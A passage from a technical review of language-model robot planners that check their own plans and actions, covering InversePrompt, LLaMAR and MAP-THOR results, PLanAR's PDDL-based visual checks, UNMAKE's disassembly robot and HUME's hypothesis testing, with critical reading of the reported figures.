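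The team tested four models on 1,408 actions in which people had marked the errors. Their headline figures are up to 90% recall (the share of errors that the judge flags) and up to 100% precision (the share of flags that are correct), but no single judge achieved both. As judge, o4-mini reached 90% recall with DeepSeek-R1 as editor, but a fifth of its flags were wrong. DeepSeek-R1 reached 100% precision as judge in two pairings, but found only 62% and 68% of the errors. Gemini 2.5 in both roles gave the best balance, with 89% recall and 99% precision. A program with fixed rules had 22% recall and 71% precision.

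The judges were good at finding local faults, such as someone turning off a microwave that was never on, or slicing bread for a sandwich and never assembling it. They did worse when the meaning of an action depended on something much earlier or later in the log, or missing from it. In one case, a person setting a table picked up a plate, put it down and picked up a plate again. The judge flagged the second pick-up as unnecessary, but the person was fetching a second plate. Because people produced the logs, this study measures how well models find people's errors, which may be easier than finding their own. Hariharan and colleagues also scored the cleaned lists by hand, so the results don't show whether a robot could carry out those lists.

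InversePrompt checks an action by reasoning backwards from its result. *Self-Corrective Task Planning by Inverse Prompting with Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a robot is in room 1 and a ball is in room 2. The plan starts with picking up the ball in room 2. The model predicts that the robot will then be in room 2 with the ball in its gripper. It then works out the opposite action, dropping the ball in room 2, and predicts the state after that. The ball is back where it started, but the robot is in room 2 instead of room 1. This mismatch shows that the plan left out the robot's move to room 2. Under ordinary self-critique, the model also rejected the action, but gave the false reason that the ball wasn't in room 2.

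Lee and colleagues tested the method on moving balls, stacking blocks and sharing ingredients between pots, with 20 cases at each of two difficulty levels. These are the average success rates:

| Method | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 54% | 59% |
| Ordinary self-critique | 61% | 72% |
| Program with fixed rules | 70% | 89% |
| InversePrompt | 78% | 89% |

The verdicts were less reliable than these rates suggest. On the easier block puzzles, GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 90% of cases, but only 35% of its judgements were right. If both figures describe the same final plans, it rejected at least 11 of 18 valid ones. The method also suits actions with a natural opposite, such as picking up and putting down, better than irreversible ones, such as slicing a tomato.

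The team also ran the system on a real robot arm. At one point the plan called for the arm to pick up granola while it was already holding a mushroom. InversePrompt detected the conflict. Ordinary self-critique approved the action, and the arm collided with the mushroom when it tried to pick up the granola.

Some robots follow a computer program instead of a list of named actions, and errors are harder to see in code than in such a list. In *LLM-Driven Corrective Robot Operation Code Generation with Static Text-Based Simulation* (Wang, Rong and colleagues, 2025), one language model writes the program and another describes in words the motion it would cause, such as a drone climbing ten metres and turning east. An evaluator, the third role, compares this description with the instruction and reports any mismatch to the first model. The second model's prompt defines each command and gives conventions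 that are easy to get wrong, such as that a drone flies upwards when its vertical coordinate decreases.

On 20 drone tasks of 6 to 19 actions each, this method succeeded 85% of the time with o3-mini and 90% with o4-mini. An established method that ran each program in a flight simulator and described the results reached 85% and 88.3%. When a model compared the code with the instruction without first describing the motion, success fell to 43.3% and 33.3%. As in Bohnet and colleagues' work, the models found more errors when they had to write out the consequences of each action.

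The language model could match the simulator because little in these tasks depended on physics. The drone flew in open air, so arithmetic on the commands was enough to work out its path. In tests on a real drone and a small ground vehicle, with eight tasks each, success rates were between 87.5% and 91.7%. These tests don't show that a language model could predict outcomes that depend more on physics, such as whether a gripper will hold a wet tomato.

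### Errors in the plan and errors in the world

All these checks ask whether the goal would follow if the description of the scene were true and every action had its usual effect. They can find an error only if it contradicts the description, the rules or the goal. In the groceries example, that separates the possible failures as follows:

| Problem | Can a check before acting find it? |
|---|---|
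| The plan never opens the fridge | Yes, if the description says the fridge is shut |
| The robot picks up the lettuce while its only hand holds the tomato | Yes, from the rule that it can hold one object |
| The plan ends with the lettuce still on the counter | Yes, by comparing the final state with the goal |
| The description leaves out the loaf behind the toaster | No, the robot needs another view of the counter |
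| The description lists a tomato that someone has since taken | No, the robot has to look again |
| The tomato slips out of the gripper | No, because it hasn't happened yet |

The puzzle prompts list the position of every object correctly, so the puzzles don't show what happens when the description is wrong. The model judges the plan without outside help, but the correct positions serve as an oracle. A robot has to build the list from its own camera images, and a critic that relies on that list will repeat any mistakes in it, as PerceptTwin's simulator does.

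Models can get the missing facts only by looking, and they don't always look when they can. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, agents could inspect the state but committed to impossible or potentially dangerous actions without doing so. They also rarely recognised impossible tasks, even though their instructions warned that some problems had no solution.

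Checking a plan before acting gives the robot a written prediction of the state after each action. During execution, Lee and colleagues' system can compare these predictions with the states the robot observes, and it revises the plan if they differ.

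## LLaMAR: planner, actor, corrector and verifier in one loop

LLaMAR checks its work after the robots have acted, using new camera images. In *Long-Horizon Planning for Multi-Agent Robots in Partially Observable Environments*, Nayak, Orozco and colleagues present this as the main difference between LLaMAR and language models that check their own work without new evidence. They also claim that LLaMAR needs no oracle, which is only partly true.

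LLaMAR uses a single set of language models to direct a team of robots. The models use the robots' pooled observations to pick the next high-level action for all of them at once. The robots act together, and the models then use new observations to pick again. A household task takes about 100 low-level movements in total. Only the small model that matches text to the robots' skills needs training for the job.

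### One decision step

Everything LLaMAR knows about the progress of a task is text, in a record that starts empty:

- The memory summarizes what the robots have seen and done, why actions may have failed, and which subtask each robot is working on.
- The open list holds subtasks that the robots still have to finish.
- The completed list holds subtasks that LLaMAR believes are done.
- Failure information and suggested corrections carry over from one step to the next.

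Four modules read and update this record in turn, each of them a language model with its own prompt. All four receive the instruction, the current observations from every robot, the memory and the two lists. They differ in what else they use and what they produce:

| Module | What else it uses | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Nothing further | Subtasks for the open list |
| Actor | Corrections suggested after the previous step | One high-level action per robot, and an updated memory |
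| Corrector | Which actions failed | A likely reason for each failure, and an action that might fix it |
| Verifier | Which actions succeeded | Subtasks to move to the completed list |

The planner proposes subtasks only for objects that a robot can see now or that are recorded in memory. It can therefore start work in a room it has never seen, and it adds subtasks as the robots find more objects. The corrector and the verifier come last because they need the results of the robots' actions to explain failures and mark subtasks complete.

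The corrector only gives advice. It can suggest that a robot move closer to a tomato, but the robot moves only if the actor chooses that action in the next step. Nayak and colleagues separated the roles so that one model could focus on explaining failures and another on choosing actions. The actor can ignore any suggestion, good or bad, or fit a good one around what the other robots are doing. Morrison Orozco and colleagues say the advice is meant to stop the actor from choosing the same failed action again.

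In the team's early experiments, models did poorly when they had to reason about many inputs and write long outputs, as a single model would if it did all four jobs in one answer. Splitting the work requires four calls to a language model at each step, or 120 calls for a task that reaches the team's limit of 30 steps. Nayak and colleagues list the cost and computing time among the system's limitations, especially compared with planners that write one plan at the start and then carry it out.

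### Two robots and the groceries

In the paper's example, two robots, Alice and Bob, have to fetch the groceries and put them in the fridge. They can see a tomato and a lettuce. The planner adds two subtasks to the open list, transporting the tomato to the fridge and transporting the lettuce there. The actor assigns Alice to pick up the tomato and Bob to go to the lettuce, and records both assignments in memory.

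Alice's pick-up fails. The corrector looks at the observations and concludes that the tomato is too far away, so Alice should first go closer. Bob's action worked, so the corrector has no suggestion for Bob. If the fridge is already open and the actor takes the advice, the rest of the task could go like this:

| Step | Alice | Bob | After the actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pick up the tomato (fails) | Go to the lettuce | The corrector suggests that Alice go to the tomato |
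| 2 | Go to the tomato | Pick up the lettuce | Both subtasks stay open |
| 3 | Pick up the tomato | Go to the fridge | Both subtasks stay open |
| 4 | Go to the fridge | Put the lettuce in the fridge | The verifier moves the lettuce subtask to the completed list |
| 5 | Put the tomato in the fridge | Explore the kitchen | The verifier moves the tomato subtask to the completed list |

Step 2 shows why the loop needs both a corrector and a verifier. Both actions succeed, so there is nothing to correct, but neither completes a subtask. A verifier that treated "Bob has picked up the lettuce" as "the lettuce is in the fridge" would take the subtask off the open list too early. Bob might then put the lettuce down anywhere, because moving it to the fridge would no longer be on the list. None of the four modules is responsible for reopening completed subtasks, although the planner could propose this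 one again if it detected the lettuce on the counter.

Without the corrector, Alice could get stuck at step 1. Nayak and colleagues found that when an action failed and the actor had no explanation for the failure, it tended to propose the same action at every step until time ran out. In many of the failures they describe, the robot, like Alice, was too far from an object to pick it up.

### From free text to an allowed action

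The actor writes in ordinary language, but the robots accept only commands in a fixed form, such as PickUp with the name of an object. The actor may use the wrong format or an object name that the robots don't recognize, so LLaMAR, like CAPE, matches each proposal to the closest allowed command.

It does this with Sentence-BERT, a small language model that turns a piece of text into a vector, or list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b:

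cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which multiplies the vectors' matching entries and adds the results. Dividing by the product of the vectors' lengths removes the effect of length. The value is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If the actor writes "grab the tomato from the counter", the command to pick up the tomato should score higher than the command to go to it. Nayak and colleagues further trained Sentence-BERT for this matching.

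An allowed command may still be impossible at the time, because the matcher checks whether the robots have such a skill, not whether Alice can reach the tomato. LLaMAR has no filter of feasible actions like the original CoELA's, so it has to try an action to find out that it is impossible. The matching can also introduce mistakes, since the closest command isn't always the one the actor meant.

### Where to look next

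When the robots can't see what they need, the actor can choose to explore. The robot turns to face north, south, east and west and takes a picture in each direction. The image-and-text model CLIP turns each picture into a vector I_d, where d is the direction, and each open subtask i into a vector g_i in the same space. The exploration score of a direction is the sum of the cosine similarities between its picture and all the open subtasks:

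E_d = Σ_i (g_i · I_d) / (‖g_i‖ ‖I_d‖)

The robot turns towards the direction with the highest score and moves two steps. It repeats this process twice, so one exploration action involves twelve pictures and six steps. If an open subtask is to locate a computer, a view of a table should score higher than a view of a sofa, because computers are more often on tables.

Adding up the similarities favours views that are relevant to several subtasks. Suppose a robot still has to find a tomato, a lettuce and a computer. A view of the kitchen counter scores 0.27, 0.26 and 0.17 for the three, a total of 0.70. A view of a desk scores 0.18, 0.17 and 0.30, a total of 0.65. The robot goes to the counter, even though the desk has the highest score for a single item. Nayak and colleagues say that the sum helps to pick the best direction in expectation. This would follow if the similarities were proportional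 to the chance of making progress on each subtask, but CLIP doesn't guarantee that, so the score is better understood as a rule of thumb.

The score also depends on the open list. If Alice and Bob have put away the tomato and the lettuce and the list is empty, the sum has no terms and every direction scores zero. The score can't lead Bob to a loaf of bread behind the toaster unless the planner first adds a subtask such as looking for more groceries. For an instruction like "put all the groceries in the fridge", deciding whether to add that subtask is the hard part of knowing when to stop.

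### The tests

The team built a benchmark called MAP-THOR to test LLaMAR. It runs in AI2-THOR, a simulator with realistic images of household rooms, and has 45 tasks, each set up in five floor plans. The workshop paper *MAP-THOR* proposes it as a standard test for systems that plan long tasks for several robots with a limited view. An earlier set of 36 tasks used only one floor plan per task and included some tasks that robots can't share, such as picking up a pillow.

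MAP-THOR groups its tasks by how much the instruction leaves the robots to work out:

| What the robots must work out | Example |
|---|---|
| Only where the items are | Put bread, lettuce and a tomato in the fridge |
| How many items there are | Put all the apples in the fridge |
| Which items count, and how many there are | Put all groceries in the fridge |
| The items, their number and where each belongs | Clear the floor |

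From the second group onwards, the robots must judge when they are finished, since the instruction doesn't say how many items there are. An automatic checker in the simulator scores the result. An episode succeeds only if the robots complete every subtask within 30 steps. The team also measured the share of subtasks completed, the share of target objects the robots handled successfully, and how evenly they divided the work. This last measure, balance, is the least active robot's number of useful actions divided by the most active robot's.

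The second test is a search-and-rescue game on a grid. Robots look for missing people and put out fires, which spread faster as they grow more intense. Some fires need water and others need sand, and the robots have to collect both from reservoirs. Unlike putting away groceries, carrying a person to safety requires two robots to act together.

### Results with two robots

Nayak and colleagues compared LLaMAR with five other methods, all using GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. Act asks the model for the next action. ReAct also has the model reason about its actions and suggest ways to fix failures. Chain-of-thought has it reason about the consequences of actions before choosing one. SmartLLM writes a whole plan and then carries it out. CoELA gives each robot its own model, and the models send one another messages.

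Chen, Long and Shang (2025), in *PIPHEN*, list the same success rates alongside the average number of steps and 95% confidence intervals:

| Method | Tasks completed | 95% interval | Subtasks completed | Balance | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMAR | 66% | 50–80% | 91% | 0.82 | 21.9 |
| ReAct | 34% | 20–50% | 72% | 0.67 | 24.3 |
| Act | 33% | 19–49% | 67% | 0.59 | 24.8 |
| CoELA | 25% | 13–40% | 46% | 0.73 | 25.7 |
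| Chain-of-thought | 14% | 6–25% | 59% | 0.62 | 26.9 |
| SmartLLM | 11% | 4–21% | 23% | 0.45 | 28.5 |

The abstract of the LLaMAR paper gives the advantage as 30%, meaning 30 percentage points. LLaMAR completed nearly twice as many tasks as ReAct, the next best method. An interval of 50% to 80% is about what 45 trials would produce, one for each task. If all 225 combinations of task and floor plan counted as separate trials, the interval would be about 59% to 72%. This uncertainty is too small to explain the lead over ReAct, but it could explain differences of a few points between versions of LLaMAR.

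LLaMAR often came close to finishing the tasks it failed. It completed 91% of subtasks on average, and all the unfinished ones were in the 34% of episodes that failed. Failed episodes therefore averaged about 74% of subtasks completed, compared with 58% for ReAct. These figures don't show why the episodes failed. The robots may have run out of time, never found the last object, or wrongly marked a subtask as complete.

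The step counts suggest that LLaMAR also finished longer tasks. If every failed episode ran to the limit of 30 steps, LLaMAR's successful episodes averaged about 18 steps and ReAct's about 13. ReAct may have succeeded mainly on tasks that ended before many errors had occurred.

SmartLLM and CoELA did worse here partly because they were tested without information they were designed to use. SmartLLM normally has information about every object in the scene, but here it received only what the robots could see. It planned actions on objects that didn't exist, got stuck in endless loops and couldn't respond when an action failed. CoELA lost its filter of feasible actions and had to choose from a long list of every combination of action and nearby object. The scores show how much both methods depend on this privileged information, but don't measure how well they work with it.

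All these scores come from models from 2024 or earlier, which much stronger ones have since replaced. The scores are useful for comparing ways of organizing the same model, but they are a poor guide to what a loop like LLaMAR's could do with a current one. Even then, the choice of model mattered. LLaMAR completed 66% of tasks with GPT-4V, 61% with CogVLM and 54% with LLaVA; the last two have openly available weights. Removing the exploration score made a smaller difference, lowering the GPT-4V result from 66% to 62%, or by about two tasks in 45.

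### More robots, and a later system

Adding robots helped up to a point:

| Robots | MAP-THOR, tasks completed | MAP-THOR, balance | Search and rescue, tasks completed | Search and rescue, balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 1.00 | 28% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 62% | 0.82 | 44% | 0.91 |
| 3 | 70% | 0.66 | 68% | 0.80 |
| 4 | 68% | 0.62 | 72% | 0.78 |
| 5 | 62% | 0.54 | 74% | 0.73 |

The 62% figure for two robots in MAP-THOR matches the result for the version without the exploration score, so the whole comparison probably used that version. Adding a second robot helps partly because all the robots act in every step, so two can attempt twice as many actions before the step limit. In search and rescue, a lone robot also can't carry anyone to safety.

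Nayak and colleagues attribute the decline with four and five robots to the robots blocking one another in a small room. The search-and-rescue grid has more space, and success there kept rising. In both tests, larger teams divided the work less evenly, which the researchers name as a problem for future systems.

PIPHEN, described by Chen, Long and Shang, is one of the later systems tested on MAP-THOR. Each robot has a small trained network that turns its sensor data into a compact description of objects and predicts how they will move. The robots share these descriptions instead of video, and a trained controller turns them into coordinated movements. With two robots, PIPHEN completed 75% of tasks (confidence interval 61% to 86%), compared with 66% (50% to 80%) for LLaMAR. The paper's reported 13.6% improvement is relative to LLaMAR's score. The confidence intervals overlap heavily, and the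 nine-point difference is only about four tasks in 45.

The success rates given for LLaMAR and all five other methods are identical to those in the 2024 paper, which suggests that they were taken from it rather than from new runs. PIPHEN also had training that LLaMAR didn't, including in predicting the positions and speeds of objects in these scenes. The comparison therefore can't show whether the gain came from foresight about physics, as Chen and colleagues believe.

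One of their examples shows a limit of LLaMAR's corrector. Two robots had to put a plate, a mug and a bowl in the fridge. Under LLaMAR, one robot was blocked and failed repeatedly while the other completed several subtasks in a row, so the balance was only 0.33. LLaMAR detected that the first robot's actions were failing, but it didn't find a way round the obstruction or divide the work differently. A blocked robot may need a new route or a different job, which is less obvious than the remedy for a tomato out of reach. Chen and colleagues argue that LLaMAR reasons about space mainly through text, which makes it hard to judge where objects and robots are in three dimensions.

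Success rates on the similarly named MAT-THOR benchmark are not comparable with any of these. *Hierarchical LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework with Prompt Optimization for Multi-Robot Task Planning* (2026) uses MAT-THOR to test planners that combine language models with a conventional planning program.

### What each module contributes

To find out which modules mattered, Nayak and colleagues ran the two-robot tasks with some of them removed:

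| Modules | Tasks completed | Subtasks completed | Target objects handled | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | 33% | 67% | 91% | 0.59 |
| Planner, actor, verifier | 45% | 78% | 92% | 0.69 |
| Planner, actor, corrector with an oracle | 67% | 91% | 97% | 0.84 |
| All four, without that oracle | 66% | 91% | 97% | 0.82 |

The second and last rows give the clearest comparison because they differ only in the corrector. Adding it raised the success rate from 45% to 66%, or by nine or ten tasks in 45. The gain is too large to explain easily by chance, and it fits the team's observation that an actor without a corrector kept repeating failed actions.

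The verifier's contribution is much less clear. The second row adds both the planner and the verifier to the first, and no row has only the planner and actor, so either addition could be responsible for the gain of 12 points. The fourth row both adds the verifier and removes the oracle, and its success rate differs from the third row's by one point, or less than half a task out of 45.

How to interpret that one-point loss depends on what the oracle did. According to the text, the oracle gave the corrector privileged information about the environment. If it told the corrector why actions had failed, the full system had to replace a perfect explanation with its own guess, and the small loss suggests that the guesses were good enough. But the third row has no verifier, and according to another part of the paper, the method would otherwise need the simulator to report success or failure. If the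 oracle also reported which subtasks were complete, the small loss would suggest that the verifier was nearly as useful as a perfect check. The results can't separate these explanations, and a loss from one change could have hidden a gain from the other.

Nayak and colleagues conclude that removing any module makes the system less effective. Their comparison doesn't show this for the verifier, because it doesn't include a version with the same planner, actor and corrector but no verifier or oracle.

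### Does LLaMAR need an oracle?

According to the paper, LLaMAR judges outcomes from images instead of relying on oracles. However, a footnote says that the simulator reports whether each high-level action succeeded. This signal is only a yes or no, without a reason, but it still comes from an oracle.

The models also receive a text list of the objects each robot can see. LLaMAR doesn't get the usual full inventory of the room, so it has to search for anything out of sight. But in a real kitchen, an object detector would have to produce the list, and it would sometimes miss a tomato or mistake it for an apple.

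The work is therefore divided as follows:

| Question | Source of the answer in LLaMAR |
|---|---|
| Did the pick-up work? | The simulator |
| What can Alice see? | Alice's camera image and a text list of visible objects |
| Why did the pick-up fail? | The corrector |
| What should Alice do instead? | The corrector suggests an action and the actor decides |
| Is the lettuce subtask complete? | The verifier |
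| Are there more groceries elsewhere? | The planner and actor, after the robots explore |

The corrector is told only that an action failed and has to work out why, for example that "the tomato is too far away". CAPE was given such explanations. The corrector doesn't have to detect the failure itself, though, and it can't raise a false alarm about an action that worked.

The signal makes the verifier's job even easier. If the simulator has confirmed that Bob put the lettuce in the fridge, the subtask "transport the lettuce to the fridge" is complete almost by definition. The verifier has to keep track of the subtask and match it to the right action, but it doesn't need to see the lettuce. It can still make mistakes, such as accepting a half-finished subtask or confusing one apple with another. The signal does rule out the most basic missed failure, in which the system records the lettuce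 as put away when the robot dropped it.

The test with different models gives a hint of how much the text and the signal contribute. With GPT-4 receiving only text, LLaMAR completed 51% of tasks, compared with 34% for ReAct with images. Nayak and colleagues stress that the text-only version was the worst of those they tried and that losing images particularly hurt the corrector. Images helped, but they can't be the only source of LLaMAR's success, because the loop could still correct and verify its work half the time without them.

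The team also didn't measure how often the verifier was right. The simulator's checker determines success from the state of the room, not from LLaMAR's list of completed subtasks. If the verifier wrongly accepts a subtask, the robots may abandon it, which lowers the success rate. If it wrongly rejects a finished one, the robots may waste a few steps but can still succeed. The success rate doesn't separate these errors from failures of planning, searching and movement, and it doesn't count false completion claims. An episode that ends with a loaf still on the counter counts as a failure whether LLaMAR was still looking for the loaf or had marked the task as finished.

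LLaMAR removed two common forms of privileged information, the complete list of objects and the simulator's report of whether each subtask succeeded. To run on real robots, it would also need its own way to tell whether an action worked. A gripper sensor could do this for many pick-ups, and a camera could often confirm that the lettuce was on the shelf. Both would sometimes be wrong, and their errors would carry into every later module. If the check missed Alice's failed pick-up, the corrector would have no failure to explain, and the actor would send Alice to the fridge empty-handed.

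## PLanAR: checking the preconditions and effects of each action

LLaMAR's verifier identifies which subtasks are complete without a written definition of "complete", and it relies on the simulator to report which actions worked. *PLanAR* (Guo, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for real robot arms, which has no such report. Every action comes with a list of facts that must be true before it and facts that should be true after it. A vision-language model checks the robot's camera images for each of these facts, rather than checking more broadly whether a subtask is complete.

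### From "pick up the apple" to a list of facts

The lists use PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, a standard notation for describing problems to planning programs. Its basic unit is the predicate, a statement about objects that is either true or false, such as "the hand is empty". For an apple on a table, the action looks like this:

```
(pick apple-1)
preconditions:  (hand-empty)  (on-table apple-1)
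effects:        (holding apple-1)  (not (hand-empty))  (not (on-table apple-1))
```

Where objects may be stacked, the preconditions can also include `(clear apple-1)`, meaning nothing is on top of the apple. PLanAR checks both preconditions and effects from images, whereas CAPE got its precondition errors from outside the language model and never checked effects.

The loop runs as follows:

1. The vision-language model reads the instruction and an image of the scene. It writes down the objects, the predicates that are true now and the predicates that should be true at the end.
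2. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to the goal.
3. Before an action, the model receives a new image, the preconditions and a short guide to what each predicate means. It marks each precondition as satisfied or not and describes the visual evidence.
4. The robot acts, and the model checks the effects in the same way against another image.
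5. If a check fails, the robot tries the action again, or the model writes a new description of the scene and the planner makes a new plan from there.
6. At the end of the plan, a final check compares the scene with the goal.

Before the gripper closes, the model also checks whether each proposed grasp would pick up the right object and whether the fingers would hit something. If it rejects the grasp, the robot looks again through a camera on its wrist. In cluttered scenes, success dropped sharply when Guo and colleagues switched this check off.

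PLanAR uses no oracle during a task, since all its facts about the scene come from the robot's own cameras. People wrote the list of predicates and actions in advance, but the list only describes how actions normally work and can't show whether a particular grasp succeeded.

### A fruit goes back on the table

To test the checks, the team had a Franka Panda, a common research arm, put three fruits into a bowl. After the robot grasped the second fruit, a person took it from the gripper and put it back on the table, with a result similar to the fruit slipping.

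Guo and colleagues compared three versions with the same vision-language model, cameras and skills. In the first, the model wrote the list of actions directly; the second used PDDL and the planner but never checked the outcome; and the third was the full system. The first two performed about equally, because both carried on without detecting that the fruit was gone. The full system detected the missing fruit, made a new plan and finished the task.

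Guo and colleagues show the success rates in a chart and don't give the number of trials in the text, so the comparison is better evidence of how each version fails than of how often it fails.

The symbolic plan didn't help because nothing was wrong with the plan. Without checks, the second version treats every effect as true as soon as the robot has carried out the action, so its record and the table drift apart:

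| After this action | According to the plan | On the table |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up the second fruit | The robot is holding it | The hand is empty and the fruit is on the table |
| Put it in the bowl | Two fruits are in the bowl | One fruit is in the bowl |
| Put the third fruit in the bowl | All three are in the bowl | Two are in the bowl |

The precondition for putting the fruit in the bowl is that the robot is holding the fruit. This is true in the plan's record, so a program that checks only the record will continue.

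The team saw this outcome with TiPToP, another planning system for robot arms. TiPToP made a valid plan for the same task but didn't detect the loss, so it ended with two fruits in the bowl. In PLanAR's run, the first retry also failed, because the robot had misjudged how to grasp the fruit. The check detected this failure too, and the next attempt worked.

The comparison does not include a version that checks its actions without PDDL. A model that wrote its own list of actions and answered "did that work?" after each one might also have detected an empty gripper. The test therefore shows that checking during the task matters, but not how much of the benefit comes from expressing the checks as predicates.

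### How often the answers are right

In a separate test, Guo and colleagues collected 61 checks from real runs and asked eleven models to answer them. They also had single models each run the whole system for 20 sorting trials on another arm, a UR5e. The table adds a column with the calculated chance of getting six checks in a row right at each model's measured accuracy. LangSAM is a separate program for finding objects in images, which the team added to some models that were poor at finding them.

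| Model | Single checks right | Six in a row, calculated | Sorting trials completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with LangSAM | 98% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemini Robotics | 95% | 74% | 50% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 75% | 17% | 25% |
| GPT-4o with LangSAM | 69% | 11% | 5% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 65% | 7% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 with LangSAM | 58% | 4% | 0% |

Newer models have since replaced most of these, but the pattern is still useful. Guo and colleagues count six calls to the checker when the robot sorts three objects, so a checker that is right 90% of the time completes a trial without a mistake only 53% of the time. That fits one check for each pick and each placement. If the robot checked both before and after each action, it would need twelve correct answers, and the figure would fall to 28%.

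Trials also failed when the model couldn't locate the objects. Without LangSAM, Gemini 3 Pro often had this problem, so it completed only 10% of trials even though it answered nearly all the checks correctly.

The calculation assumes that any wrong answer makes the task fail. If the robot can start again from the same scene, a false alarm only leads to another attempt. But after a successful pick it can't, because the fruit is in the gripper and the precondition "the hand is empty" is false. A common error in the sorting trials was a false alarm of this kind, in which the model reported that the object wasn't in the gripper after the robot had picked it up. If the model repeats the error, the robot can't get past a step it has already completed.

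One cause is that the gripper hides part of what it holds. The same models did much better on finished scenes. Claude Opus 4.5 was 94% accurate at judging whether the whole goal had been reached on 16 final scenes, but was right on only 65% of the action checks. Measuring the gap between the fingers, as in OpenRUA, could often show whether the gripper holds something, but not whether it is the right fruit.

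Splitting a question into predicates also doesn't guarantee separate evidence for each one. In one logged check of a pick, GPT-5.2 reported that the gripper was empty, then marked "the object is no longer on the table" as false because no object had been picked up. It inferred this from the empty gripper instead of checking the table. In another log, a Qwen model wrote that it couldn't see the can anywhere on the table, but still listed "the can is no longer on the table" as unmet. A program could catch the Qwen model's mistake by comparing its answers with its written observations. That comparison wouldn't expose an error in GPT-5.2's check, because its three answers are consistent with each other even if all three are wrong.

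### Checking every step or only the end

Each check takes about 5 seconds with Gemini 3 Flash and 13 with Gemini 3 Pro, so Guo and colleagues compared running all the checks with running only one at the end and running none. In some trials, a person moved an object just as the robot reached for it so that the grasp would miss.

Checking every action helped more when later steps depended on earlier ones. In sorting, the robot can go back for a missed toy without affecting the others, but in stacking, a missed block puts every later block in the wrong place. Without checks, the robot never completed a stack after such a disturbance. With only a final check, it built the rest of the stack on the mistake and then had to take it apart, which took extra actions and time. Checking every action caught the miss before the next block went on.

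For their longer tasks, including the kitchen ones, the team switched off the action checks to save time and kept only the final check. Those results therefore don't show whether checking every action would work over a long task. The score for these tasks also makes false completion claims look minor. If N is the number of actions the robot carried out, the score is

(N_done − N_extra) / N − 0.1p

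where N_done is the number of actions that match the required sequence, N_extra is the number of unnecessary ones, and p is 1 if the final check judged the result wrongly and 0 otherwise. A wrong verdict on the whole task costs 0.1. If one of ten actions is unnecessary, the score falls by 0.2, from 1 to 0.8, so the wrong verdict costs only half as much.

### UNMAKE: a record the language model can't edit

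PLanAR depends on the vision-language model both to describe the scene and to judge what has changed. *UNMAKE* (Das, Neilan and Koskinopoulou, 2026) separates these jobs from the choice of action. Its two-armed robot takes apart old electronics. A language model, GPT-5.1, chooses from three skills: unscrewing a fastener, pulling out a component and flipping the device over. The model receives no images, no set order of steps and no rule that screws must come out before the lid.

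The model receives a structured record of the device. Trained detectors fill in the visible components and the position of the current screw, a sensor adds force readings, and a separate classifier adds the outcome of the last action. For screws, the classifier looks at a close-up image and decides whether the screwdriver is aligned, misaligned, or has removed the screw. A fixed rule then updates the record:

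S(t+1) = f(S(t), o(t+1), a(t), y(t+1))

Here S is the record, o the new observations, a the action and y the classifier's output. The language model chooses a but doesn't help compute f, so it can't mark a screw as removed just because it expected the screw to come out. The robot may attempt each target at most three times.

Das and colleagues compared UNMAKE with a fixed script on a hard drive, a small desktop computer and a laptop. The script used the same arms, detectors and skills, and could also try each target three times, but it always went on to the next item on its list. UNMAKE ran 30 trials and the script 15:

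| | Fixed script | UNMAKE |
|---|---|---|
| Steps completed without a person's help | 58.1% | 89.7% |
| Failures per trial caused by an earlier unfinished step | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Targets recovered, out of all failed attempts | 5 of 124 | 31 of 40 |
| Average time per trial | 258 seconds | 315 seconds |

The script's retries failed mostly because it repeated the wrong action. Of its 46 first failures, 35 were caused by an earlier step that it had left unfinished. For example, when a screw still held the lid, the script pulled on the lid three times instead of removing the screw. UNMAKE could go back to the screw because the record showed that the screw was still in place.

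The recovery figures exaggerate the difference somewhat. In some trials a part was already missing at the start, and the script made three attempts on it, each counted as a failure. The script is also a weak baseline, since a conventional program could be written not to pull the lid while a screw remained. Das and colleagues acknowledge that the script doesn't represent all adaptive planners and that they didn't test the parts of their system separately. The results also don't show that the classifier was highly reliable. It was right on 16 of 18 test images, all from the same three machines that supplied its training images. However, UNMAKE completed 90.9% of the steps in ten further trials on a hard drive from another manufacturer.

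Unlike PLanAR, UNMAKE needs no hand-written effects for its actions. The language model infers from general knowledge that a lid won't come off while screws hold it. But Das and colleagues note that without hand-written effects, no planner can guarantee that a sequence of actions is valid.

### Facts missing from the robot's model

Both systems assume that the robot knows which facts matter. A robot in a home may not know where the burger is, whether it is a chicken burger or which button heats it. *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents HUME, a system that has a language model guess such facts and treats each guess as a hypothesis that is true, false or unknown.

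Each hypothesis normally comes with a condition that must hold before the robot can check it. For example, the robot must be holding a can from the fridge to find out whether it is sugar-free. The planner adds checks to the plan as separate actions and heavily penalizes using an unchecked hypothesis, so the robot usually checks first. The planner assumes that each check will succeed. If one fails, the language model proposes a new hypothesis and the planner starts again.

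In one trial, the robot was told to bring a zero-sugar drink to the table. It guessed that the drink was in the fridge, took out a can and turned it in front of its camera to photograph four sides. The vision-language model judged that the can was not sugar-free. The robot then went to the kitchen island, put the can down, picked up another and confirmed that it was sugar-free. In another trial, the robot pressed a light switch, went to the living room, found the light still on and went back to try the other switch.

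The same method can correct a prediction about what an action does. A humanoid robot that had to set a microwave to 40 seconds predicted that one press of a button would add 10 seconds. The display showed that the press had added 5, so the robot updated its model of the button's effect and adjusted the number of presses.

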